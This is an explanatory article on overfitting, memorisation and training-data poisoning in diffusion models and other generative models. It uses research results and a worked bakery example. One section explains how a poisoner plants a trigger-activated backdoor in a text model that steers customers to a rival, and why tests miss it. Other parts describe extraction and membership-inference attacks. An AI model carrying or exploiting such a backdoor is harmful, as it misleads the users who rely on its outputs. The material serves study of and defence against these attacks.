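# Overfitting, memorisation and training-data poisoning in diffusion models and other deep generative models

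## What are deep generative models, and what can go wrong between their training data and their outputs?

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns from a set of examples, called its training set, to produce new data of the same kind, such as new photographs from a collection of photographs. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this task using two probability distributions. Real photographs or sentences come from an unknown distribution, $p_{\text{data}}$. The network defines a second distribution, $p_\phi$, through its weights $\phi$, which are numbers. Training adjusts these weights to bring $p_\phi$ close to $p_{\text{data}}$, and the model then generates new data by sampling from $p_\phi$.

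Nobody can compute $p_{\text{data}}$, however. Developers hold only a finite sample from it, so they minimise a loss (a measure of error) averaged over the examples they have. For a model that assigns an explicit probability to each example, the usual choice is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\phi(x^{(i)}),$$

which falls as the model gives higher probability to the $N$ training examples. The developers want a good account of the distribution, while the loss rewards a good fit to $N$ particular items. Usually the one brings the other. But a model can also lower its loss by storing an item outright, and anyone who can slip items into the training set can change what the loss rewards.

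### The main families

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an output such as an image. The discriminator receives either a real training image or a generated one and estimates the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two kinds better and the generator to make the discriminator fail. The generator never receives a training image as input, so information about the training set reaches it only through the discriminator's responses. GANs were the first models to produce convincing images at scale, but diffusion models had largely displaced them by early 2023, according to *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023).

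In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder compresses each example into a short list of numbers, the latent variables, and a decoder rebuilds the example from them. One part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the other keeps the latent variables close to a simple bell-curve distribution. To generate a new example, the model draws latent variables from that distribution and runs the decoder. The images tend to be blurry, but VAEs are still used as components of other models, such as latent diffusion models, which run the diffusion process on compressed representations instead of pixels. *Diffusion Models* (Maleki and Pourmoazemi, 2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion as the standard example of a latent diffusion model.

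Autoregressive language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They rest on an identity of probability theory, that the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of each token given those before it:

$$p_\phi(x)=\prod_i p_\phi(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A model trained on fairy tales gives "time" a high probability after "once upon a". Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, stress that the model supplies only these probabilities. A separate decoding procedure picks the next token, either by always taking the most likely one (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Random drawing is why the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs.

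Diffusion models start from noise and remove it in steps. Most generate images, sound or video. Diffusion language models apply the same idea to text, but a token cannot be slightly noisy as a pixel can. A common design therefore hides a random share of the tokens during training and has the network predict them. To generate text, the model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several rounds. Lemley and Cooper note that diffusion language models are growing in popularity, though autoregressive models remain dominant.

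### How a diffusion model trains and generates

The standard recipe for images comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Each training step takes an image $x_0$ from the training set, picks a random noise level $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and draws an array $\epsilon$ of Gaussian random numbers, one for each value in the image. It then mixes image and noise:

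$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 at low noise levels, where the picture is almost intact, and close to 0 at high ones, where almost nothing of it remains. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture and the noise level, and outputs a guess at the noise. The loss is the squared error of that guess,

$$\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|^2,$$

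and training nudges the weights to reduce it, then repeats with another image, another level and fresh noise.

Guessing the noise is equivalent to guessing the clean image, since anyone who knows $x_t$ and $\epsilon$ can solve the mixing formula for $x_0$. The network is thus a denoiser. It also yields the score, the direction in which a noisy input becomes more probable. If one writes the noisy input as the clean image plus noise of size $\sigma$, and $D(x_\sigma)$ for the denoiser's estimate of the clean image, then, in the form that *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) gives,

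$$\text{score}(x_\sigma)\approx\frac{D(x_\sigma)-x_\sigma}{\sigma^2}.$$

The score is an arrow from the noisy input towards its denoised version, lengthened when the noise is small.

Generation runs the process in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each level, the network predicts the noise and the sampler subtracts a scaled part of that prediction, then adds a little fresh noise, except at the last step. The original method takes 1,000 passes through the network, while later samplers need far fewer. The procedure doesn't use the training set, so if it produces a training image, the information must have come from the weights, unless the image was so simple or predictable that a model could produce it without having trained on it.

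Most useful models also accept conditioning, an extra input such as a class label or caption that steers the result. The loss stays the same, except that the network receives the caption along with the noisy image. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, built Google's Imagen in this way, using a language model with fixed weights to turn each caption into numbers for the denoiser. They relied heavily on classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the caption's pull. During training they blanked out the caption 10% of the time, so that one network learned to denoise with a caption $c$ and without. During generation they combined the two predictions:

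$$\tilde\epsilon=w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)+(1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

At a guidance weight $w$ of 1, the formula returns the ordinary captioned prediction. Weights above 1 push the image further in the direction the caption was already moving it. Higher weights give images that match their captions better but look oversaturated and unnatural, so Saharia and colleagues added a correction that limits extreme pixel values at each step.

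Most people who train such models start with one that someone else has already trained on a very large dataset and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. A hobbyist might fine-tune an image generator on a few pictures of one person or in one artist's style and post the resulting weights online. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) studies how to extract training data from such shared models. Fine-tuning gives each example a much larger share of the loss than it would have had in the original training.

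### Overfitting, memorisation and their relatives

An example helps distinguish the terms. Suppose a bakery trains a text model on its ten thousand past emails to draft replies. One email is a customer's long complaint about a collapsed wedding cake, with her phone number at the bottom.

The model overfits if, on average, it predicts the words of those ten thousand emails better than the words of next month's emails from the same sort of customers. Overfitting is a property of the model's performance on the whole set.

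Memorisation concerns individual pieces of training data, such as a single email. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, count a piece of training data as memorised if someone could recover from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of it. An email that meets this test is memorised from the day training ends, even if no one ever prompts the model. Whether the model then legally counts as a "copy" is a separate question, on which courts have disagreed.

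Regurgitation occurs when a model reproduces training data nearly word for word. Cooper and Grimmelmann define it without regard to what the user wanted, so it includes the case of an employee who asks for a friendly apology and receives a complaint from the training data, phone number included. Extraction is deliberate regurgitation, as when a rival who suspects that the model contains the complaint types its opening line repeatedly until the rest appears. Both require the model to have memorised the data.

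Membership inference is a less ambitious attack. The rival already has a copy of the complaint and tries to find out only whether the bakery's model was trained on it, perhaps by checking whether the model gives its words suspiciously high probability. The rival gets no new text from the model but learns that the customer wrote to the bakery. If the model were trained on a cancer clinic's records, membership alone would disclose a diagnosis.

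In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can encode a text that no prompt reliably brings out, so a failed extraction does not prove the text absent. An output that matches the training data does not always prove memorisation either. A model trained on a bakery's emails will often write "thank you for your order", a phrase that occurs in those emails but that any competent model would produce anyway. Lemley and Cooper compare memorisation to a loaded die, because the model places so much probability on one particular sequence that it crowds out the alternatives. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues add a necessary control, a comparison with similar text that was not in the training set. Only a probability well above that baseline is evidence of memorisation. They also count a text as part of the training set if the set contains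 a near-duplicate, since a model that trained on a copy with one comma changed has, for practical purposes, trained on the text.

A generated image hardly ever matches its original pixel for pixel, so "near-exact" has to be defined by a numerical threshold. Nasr and colleagues call a training image extractable if some efficient procedure, without receiving the image as input, produces a picture whose pixel-by-pixel distance from it falls below a fixed threshold. This test is deliberately narrow. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a generated scene in which Darth Vader has a bicycle accident in Telford. The character is recognisable, but no training image showed that event, so the picture is not memorised. It may still raise copyright problems, just as a new but recognisable portrait of a private person may violate that person's privacy.

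### Why an average can look healthy while single examples leak

Developers measure overfitting as the average error on fresh data minus the average error on the training set. Saharia and colleagues reported that they "do not find over-fitting to be an issue" with Imagen and thought further training might improve it. Nasr and colleagues later recovered individual training images from the same model.

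Both reports can be right. Imagen trained on roughly 860 million image-caption pairs. Suppose it reproduced a hundred of them with no error and performed on the rest exactly as it does on new data. Its average training loss would be lower by about one part in 8.6 million, which is too little to notice on a plot of training loss, but the hundred people in the pictures would be fully exposed. A model can also do slightly better on every training example than on new ones, and so overfit measurably, without holding enough of any single example for someone to recover it.

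Nasr and colleagues concluded that the notion of overfitting may need to be widened to include memorisation. In *SoK*, a survey of memorisation research, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) prefer to keep the two separate. Their usage is more helpful because it makes clear that a check for overfitting does not check for memorisation. They also report that memorisation usually begins before overfitting, so a developer who stops training at the first sign of overfitting will usually have stopped too late to prevent memorisation.

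### Data that gets out and data that gets in

In data poisoning, someone adds or alters training examples to change how the finished model behaves. The bakery trains its model on every message it receives, so a competitor could attempt a simple attack by sending fifty messages that say the shop closes on Saturdays. The attack would succeed if the model then told customers the same thing.

A subtler competitor plants a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. His fifty messages all mention "lavender sponge", and the quoted reply in each one recommends his own shop. The model still answers ordinary enquiries normally, but it sends customers who ask about lavender sponge to his shop. In an image generator, the trigger might be an odd phrase in the prompt or a pattern that the attacker mixes into the starting noise. Routine testing tends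 to miss a backdoor for much the same reason that it misses a memorised image. The test questions do not happen to include the trigger, so the average score does not change.

The attack's size can be measured by its poison count, the number of planted examples (here fifty), or by its poisoning rate, their share of the training set (here 0.5%). If the bakery had ten million emails, the same fifty messages would give a poisoning rate of 0.0005%. Whether an attack's success depends on the count or the rate greatly affects how safe a very large model is.

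In computer security terms, memorisation is a failure of privacy, because the model leaks information that should have stayed in the training set, and poisoning is a failure of integrity, because material that should not be in the training set corrupts the model. In both, a small part of the training set has a disproportionate influence, which the same quantity can measure. Usynin and colleagues, following a definition by Vitaly Feldman, measure the influence of a training example $i$ on an item $j$ as the model's average performance on $j$ when $i$ was in the training set, minus its average performance on $j$ when $i$ was left out. When $i$ and $j$ are the same example, the result is its self-influence, which Feldman used as his definition of memorisation. A poisoner wants a few planted examples to have a large influence on other inputs that contain the poisoner's trigger, and "performance"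 then means that the model does what the poisoner intended.

Self-influence can be low even for material that a model has memorised in Cooper and Grimmelmann's sense. If a photograph appears in the training set a hundred times, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so the self-influence of each copy is close to zero. Yet the photograph may be among the easiest to recover from the model. For repeated material, the influence comes from the copies as a group.

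Memorisation can result from ordinary training on ordinary data, with no attacker involved during training, and it harms the people whose data the model holds. Poisoning usually requires someone to prepare the examples in advance, and it harms the people who later rely on the outputs.

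## Why would a perfect fit to the training data mean copying it?

In each of the main families of generative model, the model with the lowest possible training loss reproduces its training set. Large models rarely reach this point, because training on a large dataset ends long before it, but lowering the loss further would eventually lead to copying.

### Likelihood models and GANs

Suppose the bakery's ten thousand emails are all different. A text model has a total probability of 1 to divide among all possible emails, so any probability it gives to emails outside the training set leaves less for those inside. The average of $-\log p_\phi$ is therefore lowest when each training email gets exactly 1/10,000 and every other text gets zero.

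An autoregressive model reaches this optimum by matching how often each continuation occurs in the training data. If forty emails begin "My cake" and ten of those continue with "collapsed", the model gives "collapsed" a probability of exactly 1/4. A few words later, only one email still matches the text, so each of its remaining tokens gets a probability of 1. Every sample from this model is therefore a word-for-word copy of one of the ten thousand emails.

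Image values are nearly continuous, and for continuous data the likelihood has no upper limit. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, illustrate this with the kernel density estimate, which averages Gaussians of width $\sigma$ centred on each training example. Narrower Gaussians are taller, so as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero the training likelihood goes to infinity and samples become exact copies of training examples. A VAE with a flexible enough decoder can do the same by dividing the latent space into $N$ equally probable regions, one for each training image, and decoding every point in a region to that region's image plus a little noise.

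A GAN does not maximise a likelihood, but with an unlimited discriminator its training also rewards copying. Such a discriminator could store every training image and label everything else fake, including a new and perfectly realistic photograph. The generator could keep the discriminator's accuracy at chance only by reproducing the training images in their original proportions. *When do GANs replicate?* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2021) considers the extreme case of a single training image, where training pushes the generator to turn every random input into that image. Real discriminators have limited capacity, so a large training set is much harder to copy in this way.

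### The best possible denoiser

For diffusion models the optimum has an exact formula. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, derive it for a training set $y_1,\dots,y_N$. Training picks one of these examples at random and adds Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$, so the noisy inputs follow a mixture of $N$ Gaussians, one centred on each training example:

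$$p_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal N(x;\,y_i,\,\sigma^2 I).$$

Any of the training examples could have produced a given noisy input $x$, some more plausibly than others. The denoiser $D$ must give one answer for all of them, and $x$ contributes to the loss in proportion to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal N(x;\,y_i,\,\sigma^2 I)\,\|D(x)-y_i\|^2 .$$

A sufficiently flexible network can choose its answer at each $x$ separately. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives

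$$D^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i(x)\,y_i,\qquad w_i(x)=\frac{\exp\!\left(-\|x-y_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\|x-y_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}.$$

The best denoiser is thus a weighted average of the training examples. Each weight is the probability that $x$ came from that example, given that it came from one of them. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) interprets the formula in the same way, as the average of the clean data given the noisy input. The matching score is the gradient of $\log p_\sigma$. Differentiating each bump multiplies it by $(y_i-x)/\sigma^2$, and dividing by the sum of the bumps leaves

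$$\nabla_x\log p_\sigma(x)=\frac{D^*(x)-x}{\sigma^2},$$

which researchers call the empirical score.

The noise level determines how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose a noisy input has squared distances of 10 and 11 from two training images. The nearer image gets only 1.06 times the weight of the other at $\sigma=3$, but about 260 times the weight at $\sigma=0.3$ and more than $10^{21}$ times at $\sigma=0.1$. When the noise is heavy, the denoiser returns something close to the average of the whole training set, as Karras and colleagues saw when they computed the formula for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. When the noise is light, it returns the nearest training image. Generation ends at light noise, so the final output is a training image.

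*On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) showed that trained networks can come close to this optimum. It counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and ten times the usual number of passes through the data, over 90% of the generated images were copies. With all 50,000 images and the standard recipe, none were. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) concludes that any creativity diffusion models show comes from optimising their objective imperfectly.

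Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, proved that the empirical score approaches the true one as the training set grows, but that a model using it still copies the training data. With enough examples, the empirical score is accurate enough for standard theorems to guarantee that the generated distribution is close to the real one. Yet each output is a training example with a slight Gaussian blur, exactly what a kernel density estimate would produce. Similarly, photocopying random passport photos from a file of a million would give a realistic sample of the population's faces, but every face would belong to somebody in the file. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, note that the empirical score recreates training samples unless their number grows exponentially with the number of values in each example.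 No collection of photographs is anywhere near that large.

### Two training points

The smallest case that shows the effect has one-dimensional data and two training points, −1 and +1, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Write $s$ for the standard deviation of the noise. The two weights are proportional to $e^{-x/s^2}$ and $e^{x/s^2}$, so the weighted average of −1 and +1 is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{e^{x/s^2}-e^{-x/s^2}}{e^{x/s^2}+e^{-x/s^2}}=\tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{s^2}\right).$$

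The best denoiser for the true distribution is different. Clean values have variance 1 and the noise adds $s^2$, so for a noisy value $x$ the best guess of the clean value is $x/(1+s^2)$. At $x=0.3$ the two denoisers compare as follows.

| Noise $s$ | Training-optimal denoiser | True denoiser | Training-optimal score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.15 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.997 | 0.275 | +7.7 | −0.28 |

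At $s=1$ the two denoisers differ only slightly. At $s=0.3$ the empirical denoiser returns a training point, and the two scores have opposite signs. The true score pushes the sample weakly back towards zero, where the bell curve is highest, while the empirical score pushes it strongly towards +1.

A sampler that adds no new noise as it runs will move every positive starting value to +1 and every negative one to −1. A thousand samples would contain about five hundred copies of each training point. The value 0.3 would never appear, although it is an ordinary draw from a standard normal distribution.

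### Why classifiers can fit everything and still predict

Fitting the training data perfectly is not always a fault. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys work showing that large classifiers, networks that assign labels to inputs, can fit an entire training set even when its labels are random. Networks with that much capacity still predict well when the labels are real. Theorists call it benign overfitting when a model fits every training example, errors included, and still does well on new ones.

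Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that diffusion models have no equivalent of a classifier that fits its training data perfectly and still generalises. A classifier's loss depends only on its answers at the training inputs. Many functions give the right label at all of them, and training tends to find one that also behaves sensibly in between. The diffusion loss adds Gaussian noise, which can land anywhere, so it determines the best answer at every possible input. In the two-point example, 0.3 is not a training point, but the best answer there is still 0.997 when $s$ is 0.3. The loss therefore has only one minimiser, which copies the training data. The minimiser's loss is above zero because several training examples can lead to the same noisy input, and no single answer suits them all.

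The two kinds of model also differ in what they output. A classifier that has stored the label "sparrow" for an odd photograph still outputs only the word "sparrow", whereas a generator that has stored the photograph can output the photograph itself. Wei and colleagues report evidence that storing rare examples improves a classifier's predictions on similar rare cases.

Marion and Wu split generalisation into novelty (the outputs are not copies of training data) and fidelity (they match the true distribution). A model can have one without the other, since pure noise is completely novel and a copy of the training set has high fidelity. To see whether ordinary measurements separate the two, they trained image models on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 pictures and followed them from producing new images to producing copies. They measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which scores how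 closely a set of generated images matches a set of real ones, with lower scores better. FID against the training images stayed almost identical to FID against unseen test images throughout, because both sets come from the same source and a model close to one is close to the other. Memorisation did show up in the gap between training and test loss, but test loss is a poor guide to how good the images look.

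Their incompatibility claim applies to a model that has memorised its whole training set. A model that has memorised only part of it can still generalise. In *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, van den Burg and Williams (2021) stress that a generative model can memorise in one region of the data and generalise in another. Imagen fits that description, since it reproduced individual training photographs but generated mostly new images.

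### How far the argument reaches language models

A language model falls between these cases. Its loss depends only on its predictions after openings that occur in the training text, and places no constraint on what should follow any other opening. The bakery's model could in principle store all ten thousand emails perfectly and still answer a new kind of enquiry sensibly, much as a classifier can fit every label and still handle new inputs. Without a prompt, though, the same model can only reproduce a training email, because its first token must begin one and each later token must continue one that matches the text so far.

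Text-to-image models have the same freedom, because their loss determines the denoiser only for captions in the training set. Marion and Wu suggest testing such models on unseen captions to measure fidelity separately from novelty. The loss does not distinguish sensible outputs from nonsense for these captions, so whether a real network produces sensible ones depends on its architecture and training.

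Users also sometimes want an exact copy, for example when they ask for the opening of a famous speech. Wei and colleagues describe a definition, *k*-eidetic memorisation, that helps separate useful recall from harmful recall. A string is *k*-eidetic memorised if a prompt can make the model output it and it appears in at most *k* training examples. A small *k* helps distinguish common knowledge, such as a city's postal code that appears in thousands of documents, from leaks, such as a private phone number that appears in only one.

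Counting how often a text appears is a helpful first filter, but it can't settle every case. Song lyrics that appear on a thousand websites may still be under copyright, and a village's bus timetable may appear on only one page and be harmless to repeat. The conclusion must therefore be narrower for language models than for images: a model should not reproduce text that there was no good reason for it to store.

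### Early evidence from GANs and VAEs

Researchers observed copying in older model families before diffusion models became dominant. Earlier studies of GANs had mostly found it only when the training procedure was altered. Feng and colleagues trained two leading image GANs, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, using the published recipes on subsets of 200 to 30,000 photographs of faces, flowers or bedrooms. On the small subsets, the generators produced almost exact copies. The share of copies fell roughly exponentially as the subset grew, for both GANs and all three kinds of photograph. These figures are more likely too low than too high, because Feng and colleagues measured the distance between images pixel by pixel, so a copy shifted slightly to one side would have counted as new.

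They also asked people to rate the images. In three of the six combinations of GAN and dataset, ratings were high for the smallest subsets, where the GAN was copying, then fell, then rose again as the data grew. The other three showed only part of this pattern. Attractive images from a model trained on a few hundred images may therefore be a sign of copying.

FID and two other popular scores barely changed when Meehan and colleagues shrank the bumps of a kernel density estimate until it only repeated training points, so the scores did not detect the copying. Meehan and colleagues instead measure the distance from each generated item, and from each item in a fresh sample of real data, to the nearest training example. If the generated items are systematically closer than the fresh ones, the model is copying. The test first divides the data into groups of similar items and compares within each,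 because poor performance in one region could otherwise offset copying in another.

By this test, VAEs trained on handwritten digits copied more as Meehan and colleagues made the models larger. BigGAN's pictures of coffee, soap bubbles and schooners lay closer to its training images than fresh photographs did, until the researchers raised a setting that controls variety almost to its maximum. The BigGAN result is weaker because they had only 50 fresh photographs per class and could form only three groups. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) later showed on artificial data that the cancelling can persist within a group, and that testing each training example separately catches copying that the earlier test misses.

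Van den Burg and Williams asked instead how much a VAE depends on one particular example. Their score for example $x_i$ is

$$M_i=\log P(x_i\mid \mathcal D)-\log P(x_i\mid \mathcal D\setminus x_i),$$

which is self-influence on a logarithmic scale, with $\mathcal D$ standing for the training set. Retraining for every example would cost too much, so they held out a tenth of the data at a time and repeated the whole exercise ten times. One handwritten digit had a log-probability of about −178 when left out and −97 when included, which made an extreme outlier look like an average specimen of its class.

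With a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments to the weights at each step), the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but some examples still scored high. With the higher rate, high scores appeared before the gap did. The scores were also not strongly related to a nearest-neighbour comparison between training images and generated ones. A high score does not prove that anyone could recover the example from the model, because it measures how much the model's probabilities depend on the example, not whether the model ever generates a near-exact copy.

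## Why do large models mostly produce new material?

Large diffusion models mostly produce new images, so their training must stop short of the copying minimum, at a point where the outputs still look like real data. Researchers have proposed four explanations. The network may be too small to store its training set, training may end before copying begins, the learning rate may be too high for training to settle on the copying solution, or the architecture may favour a different solution. Several of these can be true at once, but they imply different effects from enlarging the network or training it for longer.

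### Networks too small for their data

According to the capacity explanation, a network with too few parameters to store every example has to find patterns that many examples share. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, associate this explanation with Yoon and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that diffusion models generalise when they fail to memorise.

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, turned the idea into a numerical prediction. They drew $N$ training points from a mixture of a few Gaussian clusters. Their model was the exact denoiser for a mixture of $M$ clusters, so $M$ measured its capacity. Such a model can learn the true clusters, or it can spend each of its $M$ clusters on one training point and ignore the rest. Storing only $M$ of the $N$ points raises the training loss above its minimum by about

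$$C\left(1-\frac{M}{N}\right)dv,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in each example, $v$ is the variance within a cluster and $C$ is a constant between 1 and 2. Learning the true clusters raises it by about $dv/(1+\psi v)$, where $\psi$ is the ratio of signal to noise. This second cost does not depend on $M$, while the first falls to zero as $M$ approaches $N$. Beyond some capacity, copying therefore gives the lower training loss.

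In Buchanan and colleagues' experiments, trained models switched from producing new samples to copying training data when $M$ reached about four fifths of $N$. With 200 training points from 12 clusters, the switch would come at an $M$ of about 160, although a model with 12 clusters would describe the data perfectly. The predicted switch point is partly fitted, because they chose the weight on each noise level to make it match the observed one. The prediction also held in settings they had not used for the fit.

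Capacity must matter for the largest training sets. A network with three billion parameters trained on Imagen's 860 million pictures would have fewer than four parameters per picture, too few to store them all but enough to store thousands. But capacity cannot explain the smaller cases. Favero and colleagues trained an image network with about 500 million parameters on only 2,048 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which is some eighty parameters for every colour value in the training set. It still produced new images for part of its training.

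### Training that ends before copying begins

Bonnaire and colleagues measured how long that part lasts. They trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, converted to greyscale at 32 by 32 pixels. The networks were U-Nets, a convolutional design that many image generators use as a denoiser, with 1, 4 or 16 million parameters. During training, the researchers repeatedly generated 10,000 images, computed the FID against 10,000 unseen faces, and counted copies with the same nearest-neighbour test as Gu and colleagues.

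With the 4-million-parameter network, the FID reached a good level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies of training images appeared later, after about 300 steps per image in the dataset. The table shows the total number of steps calculated from this rate for different dataset sizes.

| Training images | Good samples from step | Copies from step | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
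| 128 | 100,000 | 38,000 | none |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 | 207,000 steps |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million | 9.7 million steps |

A developer training on 1,024 images can stop at any point in a window of about 207,000 steps and have a model that makes good pictures without copying. With 32,768 images, the window is 47 times as long. With 128 images there is no window, because copying begins before the pictures become good. At roughly 330 images, the pictures become good at the same time as copying begins.

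The largest figure is an extrapolation, because Bonnaire and colleagues counted copies only for the first one to four million steps. They tracked the loss for 32,768 images over 11 million steps, and the test loss was still close to the training loss at the end. Copying may therefore start later than the rule predicts.

Doubling the width of the U-Net roughly halved both the training time needed to produce good samples and the time before copying began, so the dataset size at which a gap opens between the two hardly changed. Wider networks also memorised much faster in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), where networks of width 4,096 had memorised more than 95% of their data after 4,000 passes through it, while networks of width 256 had barely reached 10% after 100,000.

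Favero and colleagues independently found the same proportional relation between dataset size and when copying starts, in larger and more varied models. They trained their 500-million-parameter U-Net on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps. By the end, the copy rate ranged from 100% on the smaller sets to 1% on the largest. On the largest set, the FID was best just before copying began. The relation also held when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and when they trained a 165-million-parameter diffusion language model on short Wikipedia passages.

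In another experiment, they trained two networks on sets of 2,048 faces with no pictures in common, and started both from the same noise. Until copying began, the two networks generated nearly identical faces. Afterwards, each network's output drifted towards its own training set. Early in training, a network therefore learns about faces in general, and what it learns hardly depends on which faces it received.

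The number of steps per image before copying begins varies between training setups. The network trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images had begun to copy by step 262,144, which is 16 steps per image, against 300 for the faces. It was far larger than the face network, and it used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. In tests on synthetic data, Bonnaire and colleagues found that training with Adam reached both points in far fewer steps than the plain gradient descent used in their main experiments.

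Stopping training before copying starts does not guarantee good output either. Favero and colleagues trained a model on strings from an invented grammar, so that they could check every output against the rules. Learning all the rules took about 4,096 examples. With 16,384 examples, the model first produced new, valid strings and only later copied. With 256, it produced valid strings only once it was copying, so stopping early would have given new strings that broke the rules.

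### Why the smooth part comes first

The two-point example shows that a network must learn sharp steps to copy its training data. At noise $s=0.3$, the true denoiser is a straight line with a slope of about 0.9, while the training-optimal denoiser is close to a step, with a slope of 11 at zero. That slope rises to 100 at $s=0.1$. With more training points, there is a step between each neighbouring pair. The empirical score therefore has a smooth part, which any large sample from the same source would give, and a jagged part, which depends on exactly which examples are in the training set.

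Neural networks tend to fit smooth functions before rapidly varying ones, a tendency that researchers call spectral bias. Bonnaire and colleagues think the long delay before copying probably stems from it. To study the delay exactly, they turned to a random-features network. This has two layers. The weights of the first are random numbers that stay fixed, and training changes only the second. The training data are Gaussian. Because the output is linear in the trained weights, the distance from the final solution splits into separate components, and each shrinks at its own rate:

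$$e_k(\tau)=e_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_k\tau}.$$

Here $\tau$ is training time and the $\lambda_k$ are proportional to the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how the fixed features correlate across the noisy training data. A component with an eigenvalue a thousand times smaller takes a thousand times longer to learn.

They calculated these eigenvalues for the case where the numbers of random features, training examples and values per example all grow large in fixed proportions. When features outnumber examples, the eigenvalues that matter form two well-separated groups. The large ones do not depend on the number of examples. As the network learns their components, training and test loss fall together and the learned score approaches the true one. The small ones belong to the jagged part, and as the network learns their components, training loss keeps falling while test loss rises. The time this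 takes grows in proportion to the number of examples.

When examples outnumber features, the network cannot represent the jagged part well enough to copy, however long it trains. In this theory, a network with enough features would copy its training examples, but only if it trained for long enough.

Favero and colleagues give a simple reason for the proportionality. Adding a little noise to $P$ training examples produces $P$ separate clouds of noisy inputs, each holding a share $1/P$ of the total. The correction that pulls a noisy input towards one particular example matters only inside that example's cloud, so it receives only $1/P$ of the training signal. For kernel methods, which approximate very wide networks, they proved that the time needed to learn such corrections is at least of order

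$$\frac{P}{\sigma^{\nu}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\nu$ depends on how smooth the kernel is.

Studies disagree on whether larger datasets delay copying simply because the model sees each example less often. Bonnaire and colleagues used the entire training set at every step, so the model saw each example equally often in a given number of steps, whatever the size of the set. Larger sets still delayed copying in proportion to their size. Favero and colleagues likewise found that the number of steps before copying barely changed between small batches and the full dataset. Marion and Wu, however, found that the number of steps fell in inverse proportion to the batch size as they raised it from 16 to 128 images, which implies that the number of passes through the data does matter. Nobody has yet reconciled these results. The disagreement matters to anyone who trains with large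 batches, because Marion and Wu's findings suggest that copying would then begin after fewer steps.

### Learning rates too high to settle on a copy

The learning rate limits which minima gradient descent can settle in. Near a minimum, the loss resembles a parabola $\tfrac12 h w^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the bottom and $h$ is the curvature. One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1-\eta h)w$. If $\eta h$ exceeds 2, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further from it than before, so training can settle only where the curvature is below $2/\eta$.

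Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Big Step*, applied this to the empirical score, whose steep slopes at low noise force a network that matches it into a sharply curved region of the loss. They proved that, for one-dimensional data and two-layer networks, training cannot settle stably at a solution arbitrarily close to the copying one if the noise is low enough and the learning rate exceeds a threshold proportional to $\sigma^2$.

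Wu and colleagues also trained small diffusion models on ten points in a plane. With a learning rate of 0.05, the generated points lay close to the training points. With a learning rate of 2, they instead followed a single bell curve matching the mean and spread of the ten points. A high learning rate can thus prevent copying by keeping the model too simple. The researchers caution that their result does not guarantee better samples.

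The theorem describes where training would finally settle, and large models stop long before that. Marion and Wu found that higher learning rates helped in practice, between 0.00001 and 0.0004. Raising the rate sped up copying less than proportionally and improved the best quality the model reached before copying began. But these gains appeared in the middle of training, which the theorem does not cover. Bonnaire and colleagues point out that models shift from copying to new output as datasets grow even when they already have a finite learning rate and a restrictive architecture, so they look for the main cause elsewhere.

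### What the architecture favours

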